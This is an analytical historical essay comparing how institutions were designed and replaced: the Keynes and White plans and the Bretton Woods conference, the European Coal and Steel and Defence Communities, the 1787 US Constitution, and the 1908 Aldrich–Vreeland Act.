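### White's plan: a pool that members pay into

Early in 1942, White gave a small group in Washington the plan that his boss, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, had asked him for. Under it, every member would pay its quota at the start, partly in gold and partly in its own currency, into a fund of at least $5 billion. A country that ran short of dollars would buy some from the fund with its own currency, and later buy that currency back. White's plan also had an international unit, unitas, but only for keeping accounts.

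The main practical difference between the plans was how much risk creditors carried. In White's plan a creditor could lose no more than it had paid in, unless it chose to lend more. In Keynes's plan creditors had to lend whatever the other members overdrew. Riddle (1943), in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, put the total of Keynes's quotas at about $30 billion if every country except the wartime enemies joined. If the United States were the only creditor, it could in theory hold claims of nearly $26 billion.

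### One deficit under both plans

Suppose two countries of the same size, Debtor and Creditor, each had prewar trade of $800 million a year. Each would have a quota of $600 million in the Clearing Union. Assume each has a quota of $200 million in the Fund, which is roughly in proportion to the totals of the two schemes. The Fund's figures here come from the final 1944 agreement, described in Young (1944), *Conference at Bretton Woods Prepares Plans For International Finance*. Over three years, Debtor buys $400 million more from Creditor than it sells to it, with deficits of $150 million, $150 million and $100 million.

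In the Clearing Union, Debtor can cover all of it. Its debit balance grows by no more than a quarter of its quota each year, but in the third year the balance passes half the quota, so the board can demand a devaluation or some gold. If the balance then stays at $400 million for a year, Debtor owes 1 percent of the $250 million above a quarter of its quota and another 1 percent of the $100 million above half, a total of $3.5 million. Creditor, with a credit of $400 million, also owes $3.5 million.

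In this example, each country has a quota of $200 million in the Fund and pays in $50 million of gold and $150 million of its own currency. Debtor can then buy foreign currency worth a quarter of its quota, or $50 million, in any twelve months, until the Fund holds Debtor's currency worth twice the quota. Debtor can therefore buy $250 million in all, but the first $50 million only replaces the value of the gold it paid in. Over three years it can buy $150 million. It must cover the other $250 million of its $400 million deficit from its reserves or by importing less.

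| | Clearing Union | Fund, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Each country pays in at the start | Nothing | $50 million in gold, $150 million in its own currency |
| Debtor can draw in one year | $150 million | $50 million |
| Debtor can draw in total | $600 million | $250 million |
| Share of the $400 million deficit covered | All | $150 million |
| Debtor's cost | $3.5 million for a year at that balance | $1.1 million in fees, plus interest that rises with time and amount |
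| Creditor's cost | $3.5 million for a year at that balance | None; it could receive up to $3 million |
| Most that Creditor could have to lend | The combined quotas of all other members | $200 million |

The $3 million comes from a clause that rewarded countries whose currency was in demand. If the Fund made a profit, it paid each such country 2 percent of the amount by which the Fund's holdings of its currency had fallen below 75 percent of its quota. Debtor's purchases have used up the whole stock, so the payment is 2 percent of $150 million.

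When the Fund ran short of a currency, it could also use its one real means of putting pressure on creditor countries. It could formally declare the currency scarce, ration what it had left, and let other members restrict their payments in that currency. In 1944 this was generally understood to mean the dollar.

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the size of the quotas, which negotiators could have changed without altering the mechanism. The two plans also took opposite positions on whether to charge creditors, which was a matter of principle.

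### Which features won, and why

The British and American governments published the Keynes and White plans in April 1943. Morgenthau sent the American plan to 37 countries and invited their experts to Washington, and Canada, China and France then offered plans of their own. British officials came that autumn and settled the main principles with the Americans, and Soviet experts came early in 1944. On 22 April 1944 governments published a Joint Statement by experts from about thirty countries. It was not binding, but it became the basis for the detailed agreement. The Spectator (1944) called it a "collation" of the Keynes and White schemes, but it owed more to White. The paid-in pool, the limit on what creditors could lose and the absence of any charge on creditors all came from his plan. The new currency units proposed in both plans were dropped, and members defined their currencies in gold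 or US dollars.

The obvious explanation is power. The United States would be the main creditor, and nobody could run the system without its money. Riddle wrote at the time that it was "difficult to imagine" a prospective creditor accepting Keynes's charge on credit balances. Votes would also have been a problem, because Keynes's formula, based on prewar trade, would have given the British Empire about 35 percent and the United States 14 percent. The final agreement gave the Americans 28 percent. White also believed that Congress would never ratify a scheme based on a new international currency, and a reviewer for the IMF thinks he was probably right.

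Power does not account for everything. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, agrees that America's economic position mattered but also points to White's own opinions, and in particular that he was more multilateral than Keynes. All the Allies took part in the design, as White wanted, rather than receiving a finished Anglo-American charter. The British won some points too:

- White's early drafts had required the Fund's approval for controls on capital. With British support, the final text let every member impose them without asking.
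- White's 1943 draft let a country change its exchange rate by up to 10 percent without approval only in the first three years. In the final agreement that freedom had no time limit, and the Fund could not refuse a larger change that a country needed to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium".
- The total of the quotas rose from White's minimum of $5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Preparation probably explains how the two governments agreed within a year of the plans' publication, but not why one plan beat the other, since both were ready. Working separately, the teams had arrived at similar aims and many of the same parts, including a central body that dealt only with governments and central banks, credit in proportion to quotas, and exchange rates that were stable but adjustable. They could therefore spend their time on the differences.

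The US Congress influenced the Bretton Woods text long before voting on it. Helleiner writes that after Republican gains in the 1942 elections, White's team removed or weakened proposals that Congress might not accept. These included compulsory arbitration of international debts and a scheme to stabilise commodity prices.

### The conference

Most of the design was settled before the Bretton Woods conference opened. From 15 June 1944 a group of American experts worked on the draft in Atlantic City, and specialists from fifteen other countries joined them a few days later. The British brought new proposals for the Bank, which the others accepted almost at once. Roosevelt told his delegation to keep to the Joint Statement. According to the Cato Institute, the organisers had worked out the delegates' assignments in advance.

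More than 700 delegates attended, and in three weeks they adopted what was essentially White's plan, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). The conference had three commissions. White chaired the one on the Fund and Keynes the one on the Bank, so Keynes spent much of his time on the institution his own plan had hardly covered. The delegations were very unequal. The U.S. Department of State's *Final Act of the Bretton Woods Conference* (1944) lists four members of Congress, two from each party, in the American delegation, while a postgraduate student at Harvard headed Guatemala's. The League's economic department sent observers.

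Signing the Final Act did not commit any government. Venezuela's delegate wrote next to his signature that signing did not even imply a recommendation. The Fund would come into force once countries with 65 percent of the quotas had approved it. No country held more than about 31 percent, so no single government could block it. The UN Charter needed ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council.

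The Fund could open without the Soviet Union only because of the 65 percent rule. The Soviet Union had the third-largest quota, $1.2 billion, and the head of its delegation was a vice-president of the conference. He signed the Final Act, but the Soviet government never ratified the agreement. *Moving to Complexity* (James 2024) notes that the Fund's five largest members were meant to be the same five countries that held permanent seats on the Security Council.

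The conference also passed a resolution recommending the liquidation of an existing institution, the BIS, "at the earliest possible moment". The BIS had transferred Czechoslovak gold to the German central bank in 1939, after Germany occupied Prague, and during the war it accepted gold that Germany had looted. J. W. Beyen, the head of the Dutch delegation, had been president of the BIS in 1939. White and Morgenthau also disliked the idea of a rival run by bankers.

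The BIS, which still exists, survived because the conference could only recommend closing it. Its owners were mainly European central banks, and they found it useful. In 1948 it agreed to give back looted gold, and Washington stopped pressing for its closure. By then it was already helping European governments settle their payments with one another, which the Fund was not doing. The case is a warning against assuming that a new institution will automatically replace an old one, since the Fund's founders had the votes at the conference but did not own the BIS.

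### What happened after the Fund opened

Unlike most UN agencies, the Fund had no interim body. It opened in March 1947, two years and seven months after the conference. Until then, the United States dealt with its allies one by one.

The most important of these deals was a loan of $3.75 billion to Britain, which the two governments agreed in December 1945. The Americans required Britain to make the pounds that foreigners earned from current trade convertible into dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. Britain did so on 15 July 1947. Holders of sterling rushed to exchange it for dollars, the dollars from the loan drained away, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August.

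The Fund's agreement did not require this, though critics often count it against Bretton Woods. The agreement let members keep their restrictions during a postwar transition, and the Fund could not start pressing members to remove them until five years after it opened. The American loan negotiators had set a much faster timetable than the one their own government had accepted in 1944. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effects of ignoring the design than about the design itself.

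A stronger criticism is that the Fund was inactive. Europe needed food, fuel and machinery, mostly from the United States, and had little to sell in return. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Fund held back during the payments crisis of 1947 because it feared using up its resources. In April 1948 it decided that countries receiving American reconstruction aid should ask the Fund for dollars only in exceptional cases, and in 1950 it lent nothing.

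That aid was the Marshall Plan, through which the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion, mostly in grants, between 1948 and 1952. The American subscription to the Fund was $2.75 billion. In 1943, Riddle thought debts in Keynes's Clearing Union might realistically reach half of the $26 billion maximum, or even more, if creditors made no use of their balances. Half would be $13 billion, about the amount the United States later provided through the Marshall Plan after being unwilling to risk lending it.

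Keynes's plan might not have worked. Congress approved the Marshall Plan in 1948, when fear of Soviet expansion was strong, and it could set conditions on the aid and stop paying. It would have had neither power under an open-ended commitment to the Clearing Union. Keynes himself wrote that overdrafts could provide time but could not cure a lasting imbalance, and Europe's deficit was not brief.

The planners had misjudged the postwar world. An essay from PBS lists four assumptions behind White and Morgenthau's vision, including that the alliance with the Soviet Union would last and that short-term loans from the Fund would be enough to restart trade, and argues that the Marshall Plan repudiated all four. Some people had foreseen the problem with the loans. Riddle warned in 1943 that the United States would probably have a large trade surplus for several years, that neither plan would succeed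 without long-term American loans as well, and that it would be hard to keep a stabilisation fund from being used for reconstruction.

### Keynes's idea comes back

Western European countries still had to trade with each other but had too few dollars to settle every bill, so in 1950 they set up the European Payments Union. Every month the BIS, as its agent, combined what each member owed to and was owed by all the others into one balance with the Union. A member in debt paid part of that balance in gold or dollars and received credit for the rest. The gold share increased as its debt grew, and a quota of 15 percent of its 1949 trade with the group limited its total debt. Creditors had to lend to the Union, also up to a limit.

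This was close to a regional Clearing Union. It had a single account for each country, overdrafts that depended on trade, and automatic lending by creditors to the group as a whole. It was easier to accept than Keynes's version because creditors got some gold, and because the United States, which supplied $350 million of starting capital, was not a member and did not face unlimited exposure. But it broke with the spirit of the 1944 agreement, because members removed barriers among themselves while keeping them against American goods.

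The Union ran until 27 December 1958, when Britain, France, West Germany and other members made their currencies convertible for foreigners. The Bretton Woods planners had not foreseen the Union, but it got Europe to the point where their rules could apply.

### What the prepared design was good for

The Fund made a small contribution during the reconstruction years. In September 1949 Britain cut the pound from $4.03 to $2.80, and many other countries devalued within days. They used the Fund's procedure, and no cycle of retaliation like that of the 1930s followed. The procedure may not deserve much of the credit, because Britain gave the Fund very little notice, and most of the countries involved depended on American aid and were unlikely to start a currency war.

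The clearer benefit came in 1956, during the Suez crisis. After Britain and France invaded Egypt, investors sold sterling and the United States refused to help until the troops withdrew. Britain then arranged to borrow up to its full quota of $1.3 billion from the Fund. James writes that the Fund had seemed to be withering away and only really came to life with this crisis. The planners had been wrong about when governments would need the Fund, but it already had staff, money and agreed rules, so it could respond without governments having to draft a new treaty during a run on the pound.

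Keeping the Fund in reserve did little harm, partly because the Marshall Plan provided the large-scale financing. If nobody had been able to improvise that plan, the Fund would have been ready but too small to take its place.

### Historians disagree about what "Bretton Woods" was

Whether Bretton Woods worked also depends on what the name refers to. Carnegie identifies four definitions: the institutions; a bargain that combined freer trade with controls on capital; a set of ideas about how much freedom states should keep to manage their own economies; and an ambitious vision that governments never put into practice. According to the first major study of the conference, Bretton Woods was dead by 1949, while one of today's leading scholars says it did not begin until the late 1950s. Many date its end to 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and some think it never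 ended, because the dollar still dominates.

These disputes are partly about words, but they affect how strong the case for preparing in advance looks. If Bretton Woods means the IMF and the World Bank, the design was a great success, since both have lasted about eighty years. If it means a global system in which surplus countries share the burden of adjustment, the United States rejected it before the conference met.

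The most useful test of readiness is whether members were doing what the 1944 agreement asked of them. The major currencies had to be convertible at stable rates, and the Fund had to help countries through temporary deficits. By that standard, the system began to work properly at the end of 1958, and it lasted about thirteen years from then, only slightly longer than it had taken to reach that point after the Fund opened.

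## Why did Europe's coal and steel community succeed when its defence community failed?

Jean Monnet, who ran France's national planning office, drafted the plan for the European Coal and Steel Community in a few weeks in the spring of 1950, whereas Keynes and White had nearly three years to work on their plans before Bretton Woods. France proposed the community on 9 May, and West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined. In October France proposed a European Defence Community on the same pattern, with a common army. The same six countries signed both treaties, but only the coal and steel treaty took effect.

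The two cases are unusually similar. They involved the same countries, Monnet helped shape both plans, and the French Assembly elected in June 1951 voted on both treaties.

### France was losing its hold on the Ruhr

After the war the Allies limited how much steel West Germany could make. From September 1949 the Ruhr Authority decided how much of the region's output Germany had to set aside for export. CVCE's *The Ruhr question* describes the Authority as short of money and unsatisfactory to all its main members. Its Council had fifteen votes, and a decision needed eight. The United States, Britain and France had nine between them, and Germany had three.

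Germans disliked the Authority, but some of their leaders accepted the idea of joint control. On 1 January 1949 Karl Arnold, head of government of the state that contains the Ruhr, proposed common rules for the heavy industry of Germany, France and the Benelux countries. Konrad Adenauer, who became chancellor that September, wanted the Authority to cover French, Belgian and Luxembourg industry too. Ophüls (1951), in *De l'Autorité internationale de la Ruhr au plan Schuman*, explained that the existing rules were so unpopular because Germany had to share its coal in a shortage, but its neighbours did not have to buy any or cut their own output in a glut. Ophüls was a West German official defending the new treaty before his parliament had voted on it, so he had a reason to make the old rules look bad, but the Authority's powers did stop at the German border.

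The French government did not want to abolish the Authority and leave German industry without any international control, and it had no agreed substitute. Britain preferred to take important questions to the OEEC, the organisation western European governments had set up to run Marshall aid, where each government had a veto.

Monnet (1950), in *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)*, predicted that France would refuse Germany's request to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tonnes, that the Americans would insist, and that "we will give in". French steelmakers, unable to match German prices, would then demand protection, and the prewar cartels would return. Monnet wanted France to act on "one limited but decisive point" before foreign ministers met in London to discuss Germany.

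The origin of the coal and steel community is useful evidence on whether power or preparation decides which institutions governments build. The United States was far stronger than France and wanted West Germany tied to the West, but according to Monnet it had "no other idea to hand". He was trying to persuade French ministers, so he may have exaggerated. But on 12 May the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, repeated much of Monnet's reasoning to Washington, including the point that limiting steel output was not the answer (Acheson, 1950, *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*). American pressure made the old controls untenable, but a French draft determined what replaced them.

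Germany could accept the Schumann Plan because it bound French industry as well as German. A realist would answer that the plan simply served France, and the British scholar Susan Strange (1951), in *The Schumann Plan*, saw its clear aim as shifting economic power towards France at Germany's expense. That explains why France wanted a plan, but not why this one worked. France had pursued the same interest since 1947, when it asked its allies to put the Ruhr's industry under international management, and had got only the weak Authority.

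### From declaration to working market

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority whose decisions would bind governments. He offered no blueprint for a united Europe, which he said would not come "all at once, or according to a single plan" (European Union, *Schuman declaration May 1950*). The declaration also left the Ruhr Authority running while governments negotiated.

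France required participants to accept the principle of a binding authority before the talks, and by early June Britain had declined to take part, according to newspapers collected in CVCE's *The negotiations of the ECSC Treaty*. Monnet had expected this, and he preferred a smaller group that agreed on the principle to a larger one that would have argued about it.

The talks opened in Paris on 20 June, five days before North Korea invaded the South. The six governments signed the treaty on 18 April 1951. The Americans worked hard for it, and a chapter of State Department diplomatic papers, *Efforts by the United States to assure the completion and ratification*, documents their work.

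France also had to end the old controls. Schuman had promised Adenauer in writing that the Ruhr Authority would close. The British Cabinet's *Schuman Plan* (1951), a memorandum written five days before the signing, reported that France would propose talks about the overlap between the new institutions and the Allied controls. In late May the Foreign Office (1951) recommended that Britain agree to close the Authority, and on 19 October its six founding governments signed a protocol to wind it up. German deputies therefore knew when they voted on the treaty that approving it would remove a body most of them resented, which probably helped the treaty pass more than any argument about European unity.

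Ratification still took fifteen months, although the treaty required governments to consult each other if it took more than six. CVCE's history of the Ruhr question dates the end of the Authority's work to 27 May 1952, two months before the treaty took effect, which would mean a short gap. That date is hard to reconcile with the October protocol, so the Authority more likely closed in stages between July 1952 and February 1953.

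### What the High Authority could do

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) gave the High Authority nine members, with no more than two from any country. Governments chose eight, and those eight elected the ninth. Members served for six years and could not take instructions from any government. They also could not hold an interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years afterward. They decided by majority vote, and their decisions bound firms and governments directly.

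Coal and steel producers funded the High Authority through a levy, which it could set at up to 1 percent of the average value of their output, or higher if two-thirds of the Council of national ministers agreed. It could also borrow money and lend it to firms. No parliament had to approve its income, and according to a European Parliament study, the treaty had no budget procedure. The main limit on its running costs was a committee of the presidents of the Community's four institutions, which set staff numbers and pay.

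Its main powers were these:

- It could demand information from firms, and fine those that withheld it or lied.
- It could strike down agreements to fix prices or divide markets, and large mergers needed its permission.
- It could set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis, after consulting the Council.
- If a government broke the treaty, it could withhold payments or let other members retaliate, provided two-thirds of the Council agreed.

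Member states could check the High Authority through the Council, which had to consent to its most intrusive measures. A Council majority had to include a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel, which meant France or Germany. Governments and firms had a month to ask the Court to annul a decision, although the Court could not normally question the High Authority's economic judgement. An Assembly of 78 members, drawn from the national parliaments, could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote.

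These checks worked differently in slumps and shortages. In a slump, the High Authority could impose production quotas only with the Council's consent, so it could not act if ministers were divided. In 1959, when unsold coal piled up, it asked for quotas and the Council refused. In a serious shortage, ministers could agree unanimously on how to share out supplies, but if they failed to agree, the High Authority decided without them. The Ruhr Authority had held a similar power over German output alone, while the High Authority's power covered all six countries.

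The coal and steel treaty did not change who owned the mines and steelworks, and governments kept most of their powers over wages and over trade with non-member countries.

### An army on the same pattern

The Korean War made the Americans want German soldiers. In September 1950 Acheson proposed a force of around 50 divisions for western Europe, about 20 of them German. CVCE's *Memorandum to the President of the French Council of Ministers* (1950), a paper from Monnet's archive dated 18 September, explains why this alarmed the French planners. If Germany recovered an army and its sovereignty through NATO, it would already have most of what it wanted from the coal and steel talks and might lose interest in the talks. The memorandum proposed putting defence under a High Authority too, with German units merged so thoroughly that Germany could not take them back. In October the premier, René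 Pleven, proposed a European army.

France designed the coal and steel plan before its allies forced a decision on German industry, but it designed the European army only after the Americans had demanded German rearmament. The Gaullist senator Debré argued in his polemic *Contre l'armée européenne* (1953) that ministers had no right to be surprised, because people had been raising German rearmament for months while the government refused to discuss it. Debré was hostile to the whole project, but Monnet's paper of 3 May supports his claim, since it lists arming Germany among the problems that had no solution.

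The defence treaty of May 1952 copied the Coal and Steel Community's structure. The Tractatenblad (1952), the Dutch government's treaty series, lists a Council, an Assembly and a Commissariat, which was the equivalent of the High Authority. There was also a court. Members would merge their forces in Europe under a common budget and could keep national troops mainly for their overseas territories. In 1953 an assembly of parliamentarians drafted a constitution for a European Political Community, which would have joined the two communities under an elected parliament.

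### Why the Assembly accepted coal and rejected the army

| | Coal and Steel Community | Defence Community |
|---|---|---|
| What members would share | Two industries | Armies, arms buying and military budgets |
| What France would give up | Sole control of its coal and steel | A separate national army in Europe |
| What France would gain | A say over German industry, as the Allied controls lapsed | A say over a German army that did not yet exist |
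| Signed | 18 April 1951 | 27 May 1952 |
| French Assembly voted | December 1951, after 8 months | August 1954, after 27 months |
| Result | Approved, 377 to 233 | Dropped, 319 to 264 |

The historian Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the defeat. By 1954 the fear that had produced the plan had faded, because Stalin had died in March 1953 and the Korean War had ended that July. The elections of June 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed a European army. And German negotiators had removed the treaty terms that discriminated against their country. Germany would have its own defence ministry, for example, and a committee would run the army instead of a single commissioner, who would probably have been French.

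The change in the Assembly cannot be the whole explanation, since the same deputies approved the coal and steel treaty six months after their election. Most of the opponents in 1951 were Gaullists and Communists, who were against both treaties. According to *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* (Deschamps, 1997), the Socialists, Radicals and independents were also split by 1954. The defence treaty's terms must have mattered too. Memories of the occupation were fresh, the army was losing a war in Indochina, and Britain would again not be a member. Deschamps adds that American pressure to ratify ended up irritating deputies.

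France also gave up more by treating Germany as an equal in defence than in coal and steel. In 1951 it gave Germany equality in industries where Allied controls were ending anyway. In 1952 every concession that made the proposed European army acceptable to West Germany made it less acceptable to France.

Successive premiers put off the vote, but it is less clear how much the delay mattered. Jules Moch, who reported on the treaty for the Assembly's foreign affairs committee, defended the committee's pace in a speech available from CVCE. He had offered to begin in May 1953, but the committee preferred to wait for answers to France's conditions for ratifying. It began in December and voted on 9 June 1954, after 22 sessions. An earlier vote would have come when people were more frightened of the Soviet Union. But premiers delayed partly because they doubted they had a majority, so the delay probably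 reflected the treaty's weak support as much as it contributed to its defeat.

Pierre Mendès France, who became premier in June 1954, asked the other five governments to make the treaty less supranational, and they refused. He then declined to make ratification a question of confidence in his government. On 30 August, deputies used a procedural motion to reject the treaty without debating its substance, as CVCE's *Debates in the National Assembly on 30 August 1954* (1954) recounts. Édouard Herriot, a former premier, spoke for the motion. He said the treaty "would mean the end of France", according to the press report reprinted in Papers Past's *Final Vote*. Four of the other five countries had already ratified the treaty, and Italy was waiting for France.

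### The substitute took eight weeks

Britain, France and the Benelux countries already had a defence treaty, the Brussels Pact of 1948. On 23 October 1954 they agreed to admit West Germany and Italy, and the enlarged pact became the Western European Union (WEU). Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the Continent, Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and NATO agreed to admit Germany.

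In December the French Assembly accepted German membership of NATO by 289 votes to 251, according to Time's *France Reluctant Yes*, and then reversed a vote of the previous week against the WEU. These votes are the best evidence of why the army treaty had failed. Fear of the Soviet Union was no greater than in August. The new arrangement gave Germany its own army, which many deputies had said they dreaded, but it let France keep its own too. Other circumstances had also changed, since Britain was now committed, Mendès France made the votes questions of confidence, and refusing a second time would have left France isolated. Even so, it is hard to believe that enough deputies would have switched if German rearmament had been their only objection.

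Deschamps calls the Western European Union a "feeble substitute", and militarily it was, since NATO handled defence. But governments set it up quickly because they could amend an existing treaty and use an existing alliance. Mourlon-Druol notes the irony that Germany got more from this arrangement than it would have under the rejected treaty.

The WEU did little during the Cold War. In the 1990s it became the European Union's instrument for defence tasks and ran some small missions in the Balkans, until EU leaders decided in 1999 to build their own structures. Dijkstra and colleagues describe a selective takeover, in which the EU took on the WEU's main functions and two of its agencies, a satellite centre and a research institute, but only three officials from its secretariat. Full integration was difficult, partly because several EU members were neutral and the WEU was a military alliance.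 In 2009 the EU's Lisbon Treaty added a mutual defence clause. Britain soon announced that it would leave the WEU, and the remaining members dissolved it in June 2011, years after the EU had taken over most of its work.

### Messina and Rome

The foreign ministers of the six met at Messina in June 1955, nine months after the Assembly's vote. The main proposal came from the Dutch minister, J. W. Beyen. He had wanted the European Political Community to include a customs union, and when that plan failed along with the proposed army, he and his Belgian and Luxembourg colleagues proposed the customs union by itself. A committee under the Belgian minister Paul-Henri Spaak developed the idea into a detailed report, and on 25 March 1957 the six signed treaties in Rome for a European Economic Community (EEC) and a common atomic energy agency. Both took effect on 1 January 1958.

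The new treaties covered far more trade than the Coal and Steel Community, but they were politically narrower than the plans of 1952 and 1953 because they created no army or constitution. The English text of the EEC treaty at Lanzhou University (2024) gives the EEC the task of creating a common market and "gradually removing differences" between its members' economic policies. The EEC's executive, the Commission, mostly proposed laws for the Council of ministers to adopt, and national governments paid most of its early costs. The High Authority had more independent power over coal and steel than the Commission had over the common market.

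The French government also approached the Assembly differently. In January 1957 the premier, Guy Mollet, presented the plan there before signing anything. Time reported that Mendès France attacked it by playing on the fear of German domination, in language much like that of the fight over the defence community. This time the Assembly ratified the treaties, by 342 votes to 239 in July.

Parsons (2002), in *Showing Ideas as Causes*, argues that leadership based on particular ideas, rather than economic interdependence, explains why Europe built such strong institutions. In his account, France was the only major state that insisted on the community model. If he is right, a prepared design also needs someone in office who believes in it when the chance comes. The French record fits, since Schuman and Mollet believed in their treaties and Mendès France had doubts about the defence treaty. But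 Mollet also had an easier treaty to defend, so the comparison cannot show how much the leaders themselves mattered.

### Was this replacement at all?

Arguably, the 1950s offer little evidence about replacing institutions, because the nation states were not replaced. The six governments kept their armies, taxes and foreign policies, and they appointed the people who ran the new bodies. The Defence Community, which would have taken over one of the state's central functions, failed.

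The Coal and Steel Community did replace the Allied regime for German heavy industry. Ophüls saw continuity between the two because the Ruhr agreement had contained the idea of common rules for basic industries, which the new treaty applied to all its members. The United States and Britain left and Italy joined, but on that narrower reading this was a real succession.

Replacing the Ruhr Authority was also easy because almost nobody wanted to save it, whereas many deputies wanted to save the French army. The coal and steel community's success in 1952 is therefore weak evidence that a good design can displace an institution that still has strong defenders. It is better evidence that governments will accept a powerful new body if it takes over a job they are already losing control of.

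Adding new bodies beside the states avoided a gap because nothing had to close first. It could also leave a job half-transferred, as euro members found after 2009, when they shared a currency but not a treasury. Newer bodies gradually absorbed the Coal and Steel Community's own institutions in the same way, and the EEC's Commission took over the High Authority's work in 1967, 35 years before the 1951 treaty expired.

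## Can a country replace its own institutions without a world war?

The United Nations, the IMF and the Coal and Steel Community all opened within seven years of the end of the Second World War, so they cannot show whether governments would have built them in calmer times. Two American institutions are better evidence. The Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation in 1789, when the country was at peace. Congress created the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in December 1913, seven months before the First World War began.

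### An amendment rule that blocked repair

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but could not make them pay. To change this, reformers needed the agreement of Congress and then of every state legislature under Article XIII, which appears in *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution*. In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked an amendment that would have let Congress collect a 5 percent duty on imports. New York later blocked a second version.

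Virginia then invited the states to discuss trade at Annapolis, Maryland, in September 1786. Only five sent delegates, as Utah Valley University's edition of Madison's notes recounts. That was too few to settle anything about trade, but two delegates, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, persuaded the others to call a convention with a broader agenda in Philadelphia the following May.

Two weeks before the Annapolis meeting, armed farmers in western Massachusetts began closing courthouses to stop judges from seizing property for unpaid debts and taxes. The rising became known as Shays' Rebellion, after one of its leaders. In January 1787 the rebels marched on the federal arsenal at Springfield, where militiamen fired on them and killed four. Congress had voted to raise troops, but the states would not pay for them, and merchants financed the army that ended the rising.

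The rebellion probably won over doubters to a project that was already under way, and the dates only partly support the usual view that it triggered the convention. The Annapolis delegates issued their call when the rising had barely begun, and Virginia and Pennsylvania had chosen delegates by the end of 1786. The rebellion's clearest effect was in Massachusetts. In 1785 the state's delegates in Congress had refused to present their own legislature's request for a convention, but in February 1787 they proposed the resolution in which Congress endorsed the Philadelphia meeting.

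### Madison's preparation

Madison spent much of the winter before the convention researching earlier federations, writes Gutzman. They ranged from the leagues of ancient Greece to the Swiss and the Dutch, and he noted what powers each had given its central authority and where it had gone wrong. Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, had sent him hundreds of books, according to *Thursday, May 3, 1787*, a page from Concordia University Irvine.

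In April 1787 Madison listed the faults of the American system in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. States had ignored Congress's requests for money, broken treaties, and taxed or excluded one another's goods. Georgia had fought wars and made treaties with Native American nations on its own.

Madison blamed Congress's inability to enforce its acts, which were "in fact recommendatory only". He gave three reasons why the states would never comply voluntarily: every measure burdens some states more than others, local politicians exaggerate the difference, and a state willing to comply may hold back because it doubts that the others will. Urging the states to comply could not solve the last problem, because it would persist even if every state meant well.

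The convention was due to open on 14 May, but too few delegates had arrived before the 25th. Virginia's delegates used the wait to turn these ideas into fifteen resolutions, the Virginia Plan, which Governor Edmund Randolph presented on 29 May. The plan called for a two-house national legislature, an executive and courts. The convention debated it clause by clause for two weeks. Delegates from the smaller states had brought no rival draft, and William Paterson of New Jersey did not present one until 15 June. His plan would have amended the Articles and kept one vote for each state. The convention rejected it four days later by seven states to three.

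Madison lost on two points he cared about deeply. He wanted population to determine the seats in both houses, but the small states won equal votes in the Senate. He also wanted Congress to be able to veto state laws, and most states refused. Virginia had the largest population, so the side that came prepared was also powerful, as at Bretton Woods. But Pennsylvania and Massachusetts were also large and brought no plan, so size alone doesn't explain why the convention worked from Virginia's.

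### Nine states instead of thirteen

Congress had endorsed the 1787 convention only for the purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Under its Article VII, approval by conventions in nine states would put it into effect among those nine. This broke Article XIII of the Articles, which declared the union perpetual and required every state to agree to any change. Congress sent the text to the states without endorsing it.

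Madison had prepared a defence in his list. He wrote that if the union was a league of sovereign states, a breach by one of them released the others and entitled them to dissolve the union, and he had just catalogued the breaches. He used the argument again in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays in favour of the Constitution. This argument goes too far, because it would have let any state leave the Confederation whenever it liked. A better defence is that the state legislatures called the conventions and all thirteen states eventually ratified the Constitution.

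The nine-state rule worked because a state that refused could no longer block the others. Under the Articles, one state's refusal of an amendment kept the old system in place for everybody, but Article VII let the states that ratified go ahead without the rest. Rhode Island held out until May 1790 and ratified after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. The 65 percent rule at Bretton Woods likewise let the other countries go ahead when the Soviet Union stayed out.

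The supporters still had to make concessions to win consent. The equal vote in the Senate satisfied the small states, and Delaware and New Jersey ratified unanimously. Southern delegates had won clauses that counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards a state's seats in the House and kept Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808.

The last concession came during ratification. Many people objected that the Constitution contained no bill of rights. In Massachusetts, where supporters seemed likely to lose, they agreed that the state would recommend amendments when it ratified. The Constitution passed there by 187 votes to 168 in February 1788, and four of the next five states also recommended amendments. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June. Virginia approved by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. Madison introduced amendments in Congress in 1789, and the states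 ratified the ten that make up the Bill of Rights in 1791. Because the amendments came after ratification, nobody had to reopen the original text and send it back to the states.

The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 is good evidence that a country can replace its constitution in peacetime, though the circumstances were unusual. The war with Britain had ended only four years earlier, war debts caused much of the trouble that led to the convention, and many of the delegates had recently helped to write state constitutions.

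### A stopgap in 1908

Before the Constitutional Convention, George Washington told Madison he hoped it would adopt "no temporizing expedient", according to Teaching American History's introduction to the *Vices*. In 1908 Congress adopted the kind of stopgap Washington had hoped the convention would avoid.

In 1907 the United States had no central bank. National banks could issue paper money, but only against federal bonds, and new notes took nearly three weeks to arrive, according to the Richmond Fed's *The Last Crisis Before the Fed* (2013). That October, depositors ran on several New York trust companies, which did much the same business as banks under looser rules, and the panic spread. Banks helped one another through clearing houses, private associations that settled payments among their members. In a crisis, a clearing house issued certificates that members accepted from each other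 in place of cash, but the public could not spend them.

Some reformers wanted banks to issue notes against ordinary loans, and others wanted a central bank. Congress could not choose, so on 30 May 1908 it passed the Aldrich–Vreeland Act, which set up an emergency currency of up to $500 million and a commission to design a lasting system. The currency provisions were set to expire on 30 June 1914.

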